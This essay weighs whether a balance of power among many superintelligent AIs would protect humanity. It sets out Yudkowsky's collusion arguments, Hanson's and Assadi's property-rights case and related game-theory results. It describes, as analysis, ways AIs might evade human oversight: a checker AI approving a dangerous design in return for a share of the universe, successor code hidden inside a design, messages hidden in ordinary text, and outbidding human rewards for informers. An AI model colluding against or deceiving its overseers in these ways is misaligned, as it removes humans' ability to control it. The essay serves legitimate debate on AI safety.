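# Would a balance of power among many AIs protect humanity? Yudkowsky and the multipolar optimists

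## The question and how the dispute began

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None exists yet, but several companies are working towards one, and more than one of them may succeed. A common hope is that if many powerful AIs exist, each will hold the others back and none will be able to harm humanity. The idea comes from the balance of power between states. Writers on the subject call a world multipolar when several AIs, or groups with AIs, hold comparable power, and unipolar when one dominates. Multipolar optimists believe that competition among many AIs makes humans safer.

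Three authors set out the main positions on this hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that superintelligent AIs would make deals with one another and leave humans out. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, answers that AIs will need law and property among themselves and that humans can live under the same rules. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, responds that people can arrange AI systems so that they do not benefit from conspiring. He pictures advanced AI as Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many task-specific services rather than a single agent with its own goals.

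The dispute arose from worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users want it to have. If one AI in a hundred were misaligned, the other ninety-nine might contain it, or they might join it. Cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the people they should be serving is usually called collusion. Yudkowsky's argument also uses the ideas of conditional cooperation and logical decision theory. An agent cooperates conditionally if it cooperates only when it can establish that the other party will too. Logical decision theory is a family of decision theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own reasoning wherever a copy or a prediction of that reasoning exists.

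### Parity and protection

The optimist must be right both that many AIs will stay roughly equal in power and that people will be safe if they do. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because AIs of equal strength can still agree on terms that suit only themselves. But the two are easy to confuse. Someone who sees several companies selling near-identical products may conclude that no AI will take over the world, and from there that humans have nothing to fear.

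The dispute began in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very fast.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would differ from earlier sources of improvement, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them over millions of years, and the human brain stayed the same while it produced science and computers. He expected self-improvement to achieve little below some threshold of skill, but above it he expected the AI's capability to rise rapidly towards the limits of its hardware. He wrote that his argument would hold equally well whether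 this rise took a week or two years.

Hanson looked instead at Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computer tools to build better ones, and he ran a team on that plan for years. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to computer professionals in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thought AI would probably develop the same way. If AIs improve mainly by taking in more and better content, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

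Hanson also calculated that if a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling what its system could do, its ability would multiply by about a million. He thought this was nowhere near enough for Yudkowsky's scenario, which he guessed in a post on Overcoming Bias would need more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology, then more growth after that. Hanson's twenty doublings come to six orders of magnitude, enough to get from the critical point to nanotechnology on Yudkowsky's estimate. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how much ability a takeover requires, as well as how fast insights arrive.

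Yudkowsky also did not think that a race that started even would stay even. He imagined several states running human minds as software at ten thousand times normal speed. One state finds a way to make them think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. For those minds fifty minutes is about a year, and they spend it finding further improvements. In today's computer industry, by contrast, a laboratory result of that size has to wait for someone to build a new factory, and rivals catch up in the meantime. Yudkowsky conceded that competitors who traded most of their advances might stay in step, and he thought this could work for nanotechnology. With AI, he expected that however honestly the parties shared, one of them would eventually make a discovery that gave it the option of taking everything.

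Hanson replied that any big technology can be framed as a total war, and that this framing tends to be self-fulfilling, since anyone who expects rivals to fight to the finish has reason to do the same. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much. He pointed out that farming and industry had spread with far less inequality between competitors than the origin of life, which seems to have left no trace of any rival form. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. He has continued to expect gradual change. In a later post, which the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he extrapolated from earlier shifts in economic growth to a transition of roughly a decade. He thought that was long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to catch misaligned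 goals. The essay asks what justifies the extrapolation, which is a fair question given how few such shifts there have been.

The question of protecting humanity came up only near the end, in the comments under one of Hanson's last posts. Hanson had written that it was hard to imagine one AI project pulling vastly ahead of the others. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had overlooked the possibility that the AIs as a group could pull ahead of humans. If they had no built-in care for people, they would find it easy and profitable to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system. Hanson answered that doing so would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among the AIs themselves. This short exchange anticipated the later dispute. Yudkowsky also did not regard a lasting balance among AIs as something to hope for, because he expected rivals able to attack one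 another to spend enormous resources on defence and to race for whatever remained unclaimed.

### The polarity problem

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, have since turned the matter of parity into a small model. They define the polarity problem as working out how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking general AI exists. In the simplest version there are two AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower prepares its defence as soon as it can. Three lengths of time decide the result:

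- Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs to plan and put up a defence.
- Lag is how long after the leader the follower begins its rise.

Each AI must also go through a takeoff, the period in which it gains the freedom and the ability to attack or defend at all. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The defence is ready after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so one AI ends up dominant exactly when

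attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 25, five days before the attack lands, and both AIs survive. With a lag of 25 days, the attack lands first. Even with no lag, the leader wins if defence takes longer than attack. To survive, the follower's defence must take less time than the leader's attack by at least the length of the lag. To illustrate the formula, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a person who is fairly confident that the lag will last months while attack and defence take days. On the weights they assign to that person's beliefs, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%.

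The speed of self-improvement drops out, which is odd given how much the debate has focused on it. This is partly because both takeoffs last equally long in the set-up. As the two philosophers note, an AI that comes out of takeoff already superintelligent would also attack and defend faster, so speed still matters through the other quantities.

A more serious limit for this question is that they assume the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would be very good at bargaining. If he is right, some races that the formula counts as unipolar would end in a treaty between the AIs, and the world would be multipolar but no safer for humans.

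Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a multipolar world is safer. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over, there is a 10% chance that it shares them. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humans might keep some influence through a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that prolonged war among AIs could undo this advantage by causing human civilian casualties.

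The example depends heavily on each AI's alignment being independent of the others'. If the leading companies train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, the AIs may well turn out all aligned or all misaligned, and a thousand of them would then be no more likely to include a friendly one than a single AI would be to be friendly. A friendly minority also helps only if the other nine-tenths find it worth having as a partner or too damaging to fight.

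### How things stand in late 2026

The best models that companies have released are close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch found that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models that top the index. Google is close behind, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2.

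Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. OpenAI closed it within weeks. Who leads also depends on the measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 professional tasks but rated it poor at software engineering. Models with similar overall scores can also have quite different strengths. In the previous generation, OpenAI's model was two points ahead of Anthropic's overall but three points behind on software, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

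So far, AI development looks more like the world Hanson described in 2008. Information leaks, companies copy one another, and no project has pulled far ahead of the rest. This is decent evidence about AI at its present level but much weaker evidence about superintelligences, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about AIs that have passed the point where they can drive their own improvement, and today's models may not have reached it. Hong tested six of them, including the two leading ones, on real work from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

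A lag of a few months is also harmless only as long as nobody can use it to do anything decisive. In the polarity model, the same lag is fatal once an attack takes only days. And if AIs come to do most AI research at many times human speed, far more research will happen in a few months than does now. An AI's power also depends on the hardware it can run on, which benchmark scores don't measure. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

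The same issue of *The Epoch Brief* describes a small, real case in which defenders fell behind attackers. When developers fix a security flaw, they often publish the fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from it to the flaw. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, try this in an offline test. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The defenders had already written the repair but were too slow to deliver it. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, and breaking into a browser is very different from disempowering a rival AI, but the Firefox result shows that parity in general ability does not guarantee that defence keeps up.

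### What "protect" can mean

Even people who agree about parity may mean different outcomes when they say a balance of power would protect humanity. They may mean that humans survive, keep their property, or stay in charge. Humans could easily have some of these without the others. Someone with a few shares in a large company, for example, is alive and owns something but has no real say in how the company is run.

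Yudkowsky is concerned with survival. In 2008 he wrote that a superintelligence free to pursue alien goals would take all resources for its own purposes, "including the atoms now comprising humanity", and he later claimed that deals among AIs would leave people no better off. Hanson is concerned with property as well as survival. He argues that AIs would respect human property to preserve the rules that secure their own, and this could hold even if AIs made nearly all the decisions. Drexler's standard is the most demanding, because he envisions people continuing to decide what AI services are for. By that standard, a future in which humans lived comfortably on their savings under the rule of machines would be a failure.

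## Yudkowsky's case that superintelligences would make deals without humans

Yudkowsky published the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 34 and 35 address plans that rely on several AIs.

In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. An agreement among them is useful only if each party can tell that the others will keep it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to check this by reasoning about one another's code. Humans can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they can't take part in these agreements. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

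Point 35 applies this to plans in which humans set one AI to check another. Yudkowsky thinks such plans stop working once the AIs can reason about each other's code, or even about a range of guesses at what that code might be. From then on, he argues, a group of AIs can probably behave as a single agent. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology for its operators and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The operators hope that the checker will report anything dangerous, since it has no interest in staples. The AIs could cheat them as follows:

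1. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants. It commits itself to giving half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and lets them through.
2. The checker examines how the designer reasons and establishes that the commitment is real.
3. The checker approves a dangerous design, and the two AIs later divide the universe.

The AIs don't need to exchange any messages. The designer could make the same offer to a human checker, but a human couldn't tell whether the offer was genuine, so the designer would gain nothing by meaning it.

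Yudkowsky also describes a deal that doesn't require logical decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and this new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker can read the hidden code before approving the design, so it doesn't have to trust the designer to keep a promise.

### Why humans could not join

Later in 2022 Yudkowsky defended this view in comments under a post by Drexler. He sketched how twenty superintelligences might cooperate without knowing exactly what the others were like. Each one imagines a range of minds the others might have, estimates how much such minds would cooperate, and cooperates itself if the estimate passes some threshold. They don't need similar goals, only the ability to model one another well enough, and Yudkowsky thinks humans can't model superintelligences that well.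 He added that if humans could, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, restates the case. On its page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can easily see they are trustworthy. Two AIs might also oversee the building of a third that both trust to represent them. Humans offered such a deal would have to distinguish a design that served them from one that cheated them, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is far beyond human skill. They also consider it plausible that a single AI will dominate.

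The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a reason to expect superintelligences to predict one another well. For any goal and situation, some action has the best chance of success, so AIs that get better at finding that action should come to reason more alike, however differently they started. This argument is plausible for questions with one right answer but less convincing for how to divide a universe, because many divisions would leave every AI better off than fighting.

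### Programs that read each other

Drexler replied to Yudkowsky that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof about superintelligences, and he accepted that some possible group of twenty would include a defector. Theorems do exist for a much simpler case, in which small programs read each other's source code before acting.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose separately both defect and get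 0.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if the players instead submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. He defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different one. His simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each, while a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 0. However, the programs stop cooperating if their code differs at all, even in the name of a variable.

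In 2014 Yudkowsky and five co-authors found a sturdier method. Their program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

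1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Each program will then find that the other cooperates, and will cooperate too, which makes P true.
2. The programs' own proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

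In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that the programs still cooperate when each one searches only proofs up to a certain length, provided that the limit is high enough.

Conditional programs can support many deals besides this one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Some of those deals would include humans. But if humans could secure nothing alone against superintelligences, a deal that left them with nothing would also meet this condition.

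Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. Under their rule, which is close to the one Yudkowsky sketched in 2022, a program cooperates if the probability that it is facing an opponent it would cooperate with reaches a threshold called caution. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. In experiments with eight small programs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the information concerned the programs' behaviour.

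So AIs might be able to conspire without complete knowledge of each other, as Yudkowsky supposed. But the exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real AIs, because these programs had the full list of their eight possible opponents in advance.

Another of their theorems concerns a player that can always change what its program does without changing anything the other player sees. In any equilibrium where neither player randomises, that player does whatever is best for itself given the other's move, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defects. A superintelligence that could fool humans on every test would be in this position, and its ability to read human intentions wouldn't make it more trustworthy. But the theorem applies equally to two superintelligences that can fool each other. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if AIs are much better at reading other AIs than at hiding from them.

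### Language models and visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code.

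They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds. Before each new round, the model could read its opponent's previous program. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate populations in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always won out. Being able to read each other's code therefore didn't reliably produce cooperation, even though all but 9.9% of the programs from the second round onwards showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one.

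These models are more than a year old, and newer ones can probably read much longer programs. But the older models were reading short scripts that other models had written, which is far easier than reading another model's neural network. An accuracy of 88% is also far from a guarantee when a mistake could mean losing everything.

### Paying an informer

Humans might not need to read the AIs' minds if they could pay one AI to report the others. A made-up example illustrates when this would work. Suppose that n AIs plot to seize everything and split it equally, with a probability p of success. If everything is worth 1, each plotter can expect p/n. An AI that informs on the plot gets a share s from humans instead. The plot pays when

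p/n > s.

Suppose p is 0.9 and s, the reward for informing, is 0.1. If there are two AIs, each can expect 0.45 from conspiring, so they conspire. If there are twenty, each can expect only 0.045, less than half the reward for informing, so each does better by informing. On these assumptions, the multipolar optimists are right that having more AIs makes humans safer.

This changes if the AIs can make binding commitments. Humans can't give a tenth of everything to each of twenty informers, so suppose that only the first to inform gets a tenth. If all twenty race to inform with equal chances, each has an expected share of 0.005. The plot would give each of them nine times as much. The AIs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where informing is better for each one but worse for all of them together. AIs that could verify one another's commitments could escape it, as the proof-seeking programs do.

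The AIs may also doubt the humans' promise. If an AI thinks that humans will keep it with probability q, joining the plot is the better choice when p/n > qs. Twenty AIs would then conspire whenever q was below 0.45. In practice q could easily be that low, since people who had just discovered a plot might shut down the informer too. In another page of the supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine children who govern a city of sociopaths and reward informers from a treasure chest. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to search hardest for ways to collude when humans are about to get an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would never have another chance.

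A tenth of everything is also a very generous reward. If humans offered a thousandth, a plot among as many as 899 AIs would be worth joining. But the formula probably overstates the appeal of large plots because it keeps p fixed. The more AIs have to act together, the more chances there are for one to make a mistake. A cautious AI might also prefer a small certain reward to a gamble on a larger one.

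### Rivalry, alliances and failed bargains

AIs with different goals have reasons to fight each other as well as humans. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter argued that AIs with different plans for the universe are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They might form an alliance, but it would last only until one of them could overpower the other. Another commenter answered, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that both AIs would rather kill all humans and toss a coin for the universe than give humans time to switch them both off. That commenter later set out the payoffs:

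| Outcome | AI A | AI B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both AIs lose if neither gets the universe, while tossing a coin for it is worth 0.5 to each, so they can both gain by cooperating. The total payoff is therefore not the same in every row, as it would be in a constant-sum game, such as a zero-sum game. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for two AIs with exactly opposite goals, but he doubted that current training methods could produce such a pair.

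The objector replied that wars nearly always have a winner, and that humans are a third player because they get the universe if neither AI does. A human and an AI might then ally against the other AI as easily as the two AIs might ally against humans. This is a better objection, but it depends on which pairs can reach a deal that holds, and Yudkowsky thinks humans are at a disadvantage there. Even if the two AIs later fought each other, they could have removed humanity first.

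In a comment under the *Common-Sense Case* essay, a critic argued more hopefully that some AIs will be partly aligned with humanity and have a natural common cause, while the misaligned ones will share only an interest in opposing them. On the supplement's page *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They write that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal for humans that gave them a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near being able to do that, because developers train AIs without being able to specify what the AIs will care about.

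This part of the dispute is therefore more about alignment than bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used the same one-in-ten figure to argue that a multipolar world is safer, and anyone who accepts the figure has a fairly strong answer to Yudkowsky. A friendly AI could even read the other AIs' code for humans, but humans would first have to know which AI was friendly.

Bargaining among AIs might also fail. Suppose two AIs each make a binding commitment, before they talk, to accept no less than 60% of the universe. Together they demand 120%, and neither can back down. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the power to make binding commitments, and in this case that power causes the deadlock.

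*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) found a related problem among strategies written in plain English. A language model read each pair of strategies and decided whether one would share a sum of money with the other or keep it all. Of the nine strategies, one that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1, and one that always took everything scored lowest, at 40.4. Two other conditional strategies came second and third but refused to share with each other, even though each had full information about what the other would do, because their rules punished different behavior. One punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from the unconditionally generous.

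Superintelligences might foresee such clashes and avoid them, but the theorems about programs don't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when every program can read the others' code. A breakdown in cooperation wouldn't necessarily help humans either, since a war between AIs might kill humans too.

### If AIs cannot verify each other

Superintelligences built from neural networks would be far harder to verify than small programs. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to formally verify even an ordinary program that an adversary has written. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof for their work on small programs, and their results for a few match-ups still depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.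 AI agents wrote most of those lines in about two months, so proofs are at least becoming easier to produce. Two AIs could also avoid the problem by building a simpler successor that both could check, but each would still have to make sure that the other had handed over its resources and hadn't kept a copy of itself.

The *Common-Sense Case* essay argues that AIs could exclude humans without any of this, because powerful parties negotiate with each other far more often than with weak ones. Suppose a human offers an AI a reward for betraying its rival. Before the human and the AI next speak, the two AIs may have negotiated thousands of times. The AI can mention the offer to get better terms, and the rival can then outbid the human. Each round shifts the agreement towards the parties who are present, so humans can lose out even if neither AI is hostile to them. The essay compares this to colonial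 powers dealing with a local tribe, though one commenter pointed out that real colonial powers often fought each other.

This argument is easier to believe than Yudkowsky's because it requires only faster communication, though it also assumes that the AIs can talk and remember what they said. The essay suggests that they could hide messages in ordinary text if humans were watching, but another commenter noted that an AI that handles one request and then forgets it would struggle to conspire. The conclusion is also weaker than point 34. Parties who seldom take part in negotiations tend to get bad terms, but how bad they would be for humans depends on what else restrains the AIs.

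## Hanson's case that shared law and property would protect humans

Robin Hanson expects AIs to be restrained by the law they need for dealing with one another. AIs with different goals will want to trade, invest and settle disputes without fighting, which requires rules about who owns what. If humans own property under the same rules, an AI that robs them also threatens rules the other AIs rely on, so those AIs may oppose it along with its victims. This could work even if humans were weak and the AIs didn't care about them.

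Hanson made the case in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He compared a future run by far more capable machines to a foreign country where someone goes to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell there and needn't share the locals' tastes, but they need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings, provided the machines used the same law with humans as among themselves.

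He gave a fuller version in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expects many organisations to supply competing AIs, under pressure from customers and liability law to make them behave. If AIs revolted only to free themselves from their owners and left other property alone, Hanson thinks humans would lose little, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. He would rather not enslave AIs that might resent it. In what he calls a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies also takes everyone else's assets, and most humans die from violence or starvation.

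Hanson accepts that this could happen, but he points out that any group could try it if it briefly held most of the force. Working adults, for example, could kill all retirees and take their savings. He thinks they hold back less out of kindness than out of fear of punishment and disapproval. The first group to try it would also make the next attempt easier, and might be its victims. But the comparison with retirees is less reassuring than it looks, because workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves, and neither has to be true of AIs.

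The essay also claims that AI developers and their customers roughly choose the values that AIs act on. In a LessWrong discussion titled *What are reasonable AI fears?*, one commenter called this the crux of the disagreement with Yudkowsky, who thinks developers can't choose those values with current methods. Another replied that GPT-4 behaved far better after training than the raw model reportedly had. Hanson's argument from law matters most if developers can't choose AIs' values, because its appeal is that it might work on AIs with the wrong values.

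### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi bases a proposal on this fear. He works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he argues that AIs should have the right to earn wages and own assets, so that they would have something to lose if property stopped being safe. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it might prefer that to a risky war.

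His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people would no longer feel their property was safe, and would stop working and investing. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he cited Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

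Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that robbing Alaskans would stop useful work, whereas humans in an advanced AI economy might do none. AIs could then agree to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi answered that there will probably be many grades of AI. The weakest may still have jobs, but newer models will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings as humans do. They would be foolish to support a rule that anyone who stops working loses everything.

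Filan then supposed that the best AIs did 60% of all work and never expected to fall behind. Assadi thought the best AIs would still have reason to be careful, because the weaker AIs could strike, demand higher wages or wreck their own computers before anyone could seize the computers. But Filan pointed out that the best AIs could fill any computers they captured with copies of themselves. That makes robbery more tempting for an AI than for a human conqueror, who can't populate new land quickly.

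The fear of being next therefore depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete, or needing other AIs that expect to. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would have less to fear. Assadi suggests that humans might be able to upgrade themselves too, but his argument doesn't rely on this.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one successful robbery would give other AIs less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of attempting a robbery. If the AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try would be 39% with a hundred AIs and 92% with five hundred. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another to protect the system. The optimists hope for this balance of power, but it requires the other AIs to treat a robbery of humans as a crime against themselves.

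Assadi doesn't think property rights would help against a single AI that didn't need anyone else. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone at 5–10%. In the interview he estimated the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. By these guesses, the reform would still leave about half the risk.

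### Would the law cover humans?

AIs could need law among themselves without extending it to humans. Similarly, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in which no African state took part. Over the next three decades they divided most of the continent without going to war with each other over it.

A constitution can also exclude people from its protections. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson take the checks and balances of the American constitution as a model for restraining powerful AIs. Peter McCluskey, who writes about AI risk, has worried that AIs could restrain each other in this way and still rule humans unchecked. American history partly supports his worry, since Congress, the president and the courts limited each other's power for more than seventy years while slavery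 remained legal. Denying property to enslaved people did not make slave owners' own property insecure.

Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the conquerors. British settlers and the native Tasmanians had no shared legal system, the technological gap was enormous, and there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. Assadi expects AIs to develop gradually inside human institutions, so that they start under the same law as humans and inherit it when human labour becomes obsolete.

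The Cherokee are a harder case for him. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The United States expelled them anyway. Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and he argues that the expulsion was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. That may be true, but the settlers' property stayed secure. They could see that the government was robbing Indians and not people like them, and AIs might distinguish just as clearly between themselves and humans.

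The policy Assadi considers economically rational also involved coercion. As he described it on AXRP, President Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to farm more intensively so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land, then give up the rest in a partly forced sale. Assadi doesn't call this just. If AIs treated humans the same way, humans would survive and own something, but their property rights would have done little to protect most of what they had.

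Yudkowsky and others compare humans facing superintelligence to animals facing humans, who take animals' land regardless of the law. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand offers, and very unequal parties do respect each other's property. Amazon, for example, doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although he probably couldn't understand its corporate structure. But both are subject to a government stronger than either of them, while superintelligences would have only other superintelligences to police them.

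Superintelligences' need for law depends on how well they can trust one another without it. If they could read each other's code or build a successor that all of them trusted, as Yudkowsky expects, they could replace the old property system with one that covered only themselves. Assadi doubts that they could do this reliably, partly because one of them might hide a back door in the shared successor. He and Yudkowsky agree that property is a way of solving coordination problems, but they disagree about whether superintelligences will still have those problems.

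### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for similar rights on different grounds. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides earn more from trading than from fighting. They start with a game between humans and misaligned AIs under present law, which lets a company delete or retrain its AI at will. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or it can leave the other alone. In each cell of the table, the AIs' payoff comes first:

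| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack, although each would get 3,000 instead of 1,000 if they left each other alone.

A law against deleting AIs would be a fragile way to keep them from rebelling. In one version of the game, humans go on exploiting AIs but treat them somewhat better, which gives AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by rebelling, which would give them 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep AIs obedient. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting AIs at all, so no law of this kind could satisfy both sides.

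Trade is a better basis for peace because it creates new wealth. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, with a court to enforce the deal. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

That total counts a gain in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each round of trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of rounds is worth 3/d. This exceeds 5,000 only if

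d < 0.0006.

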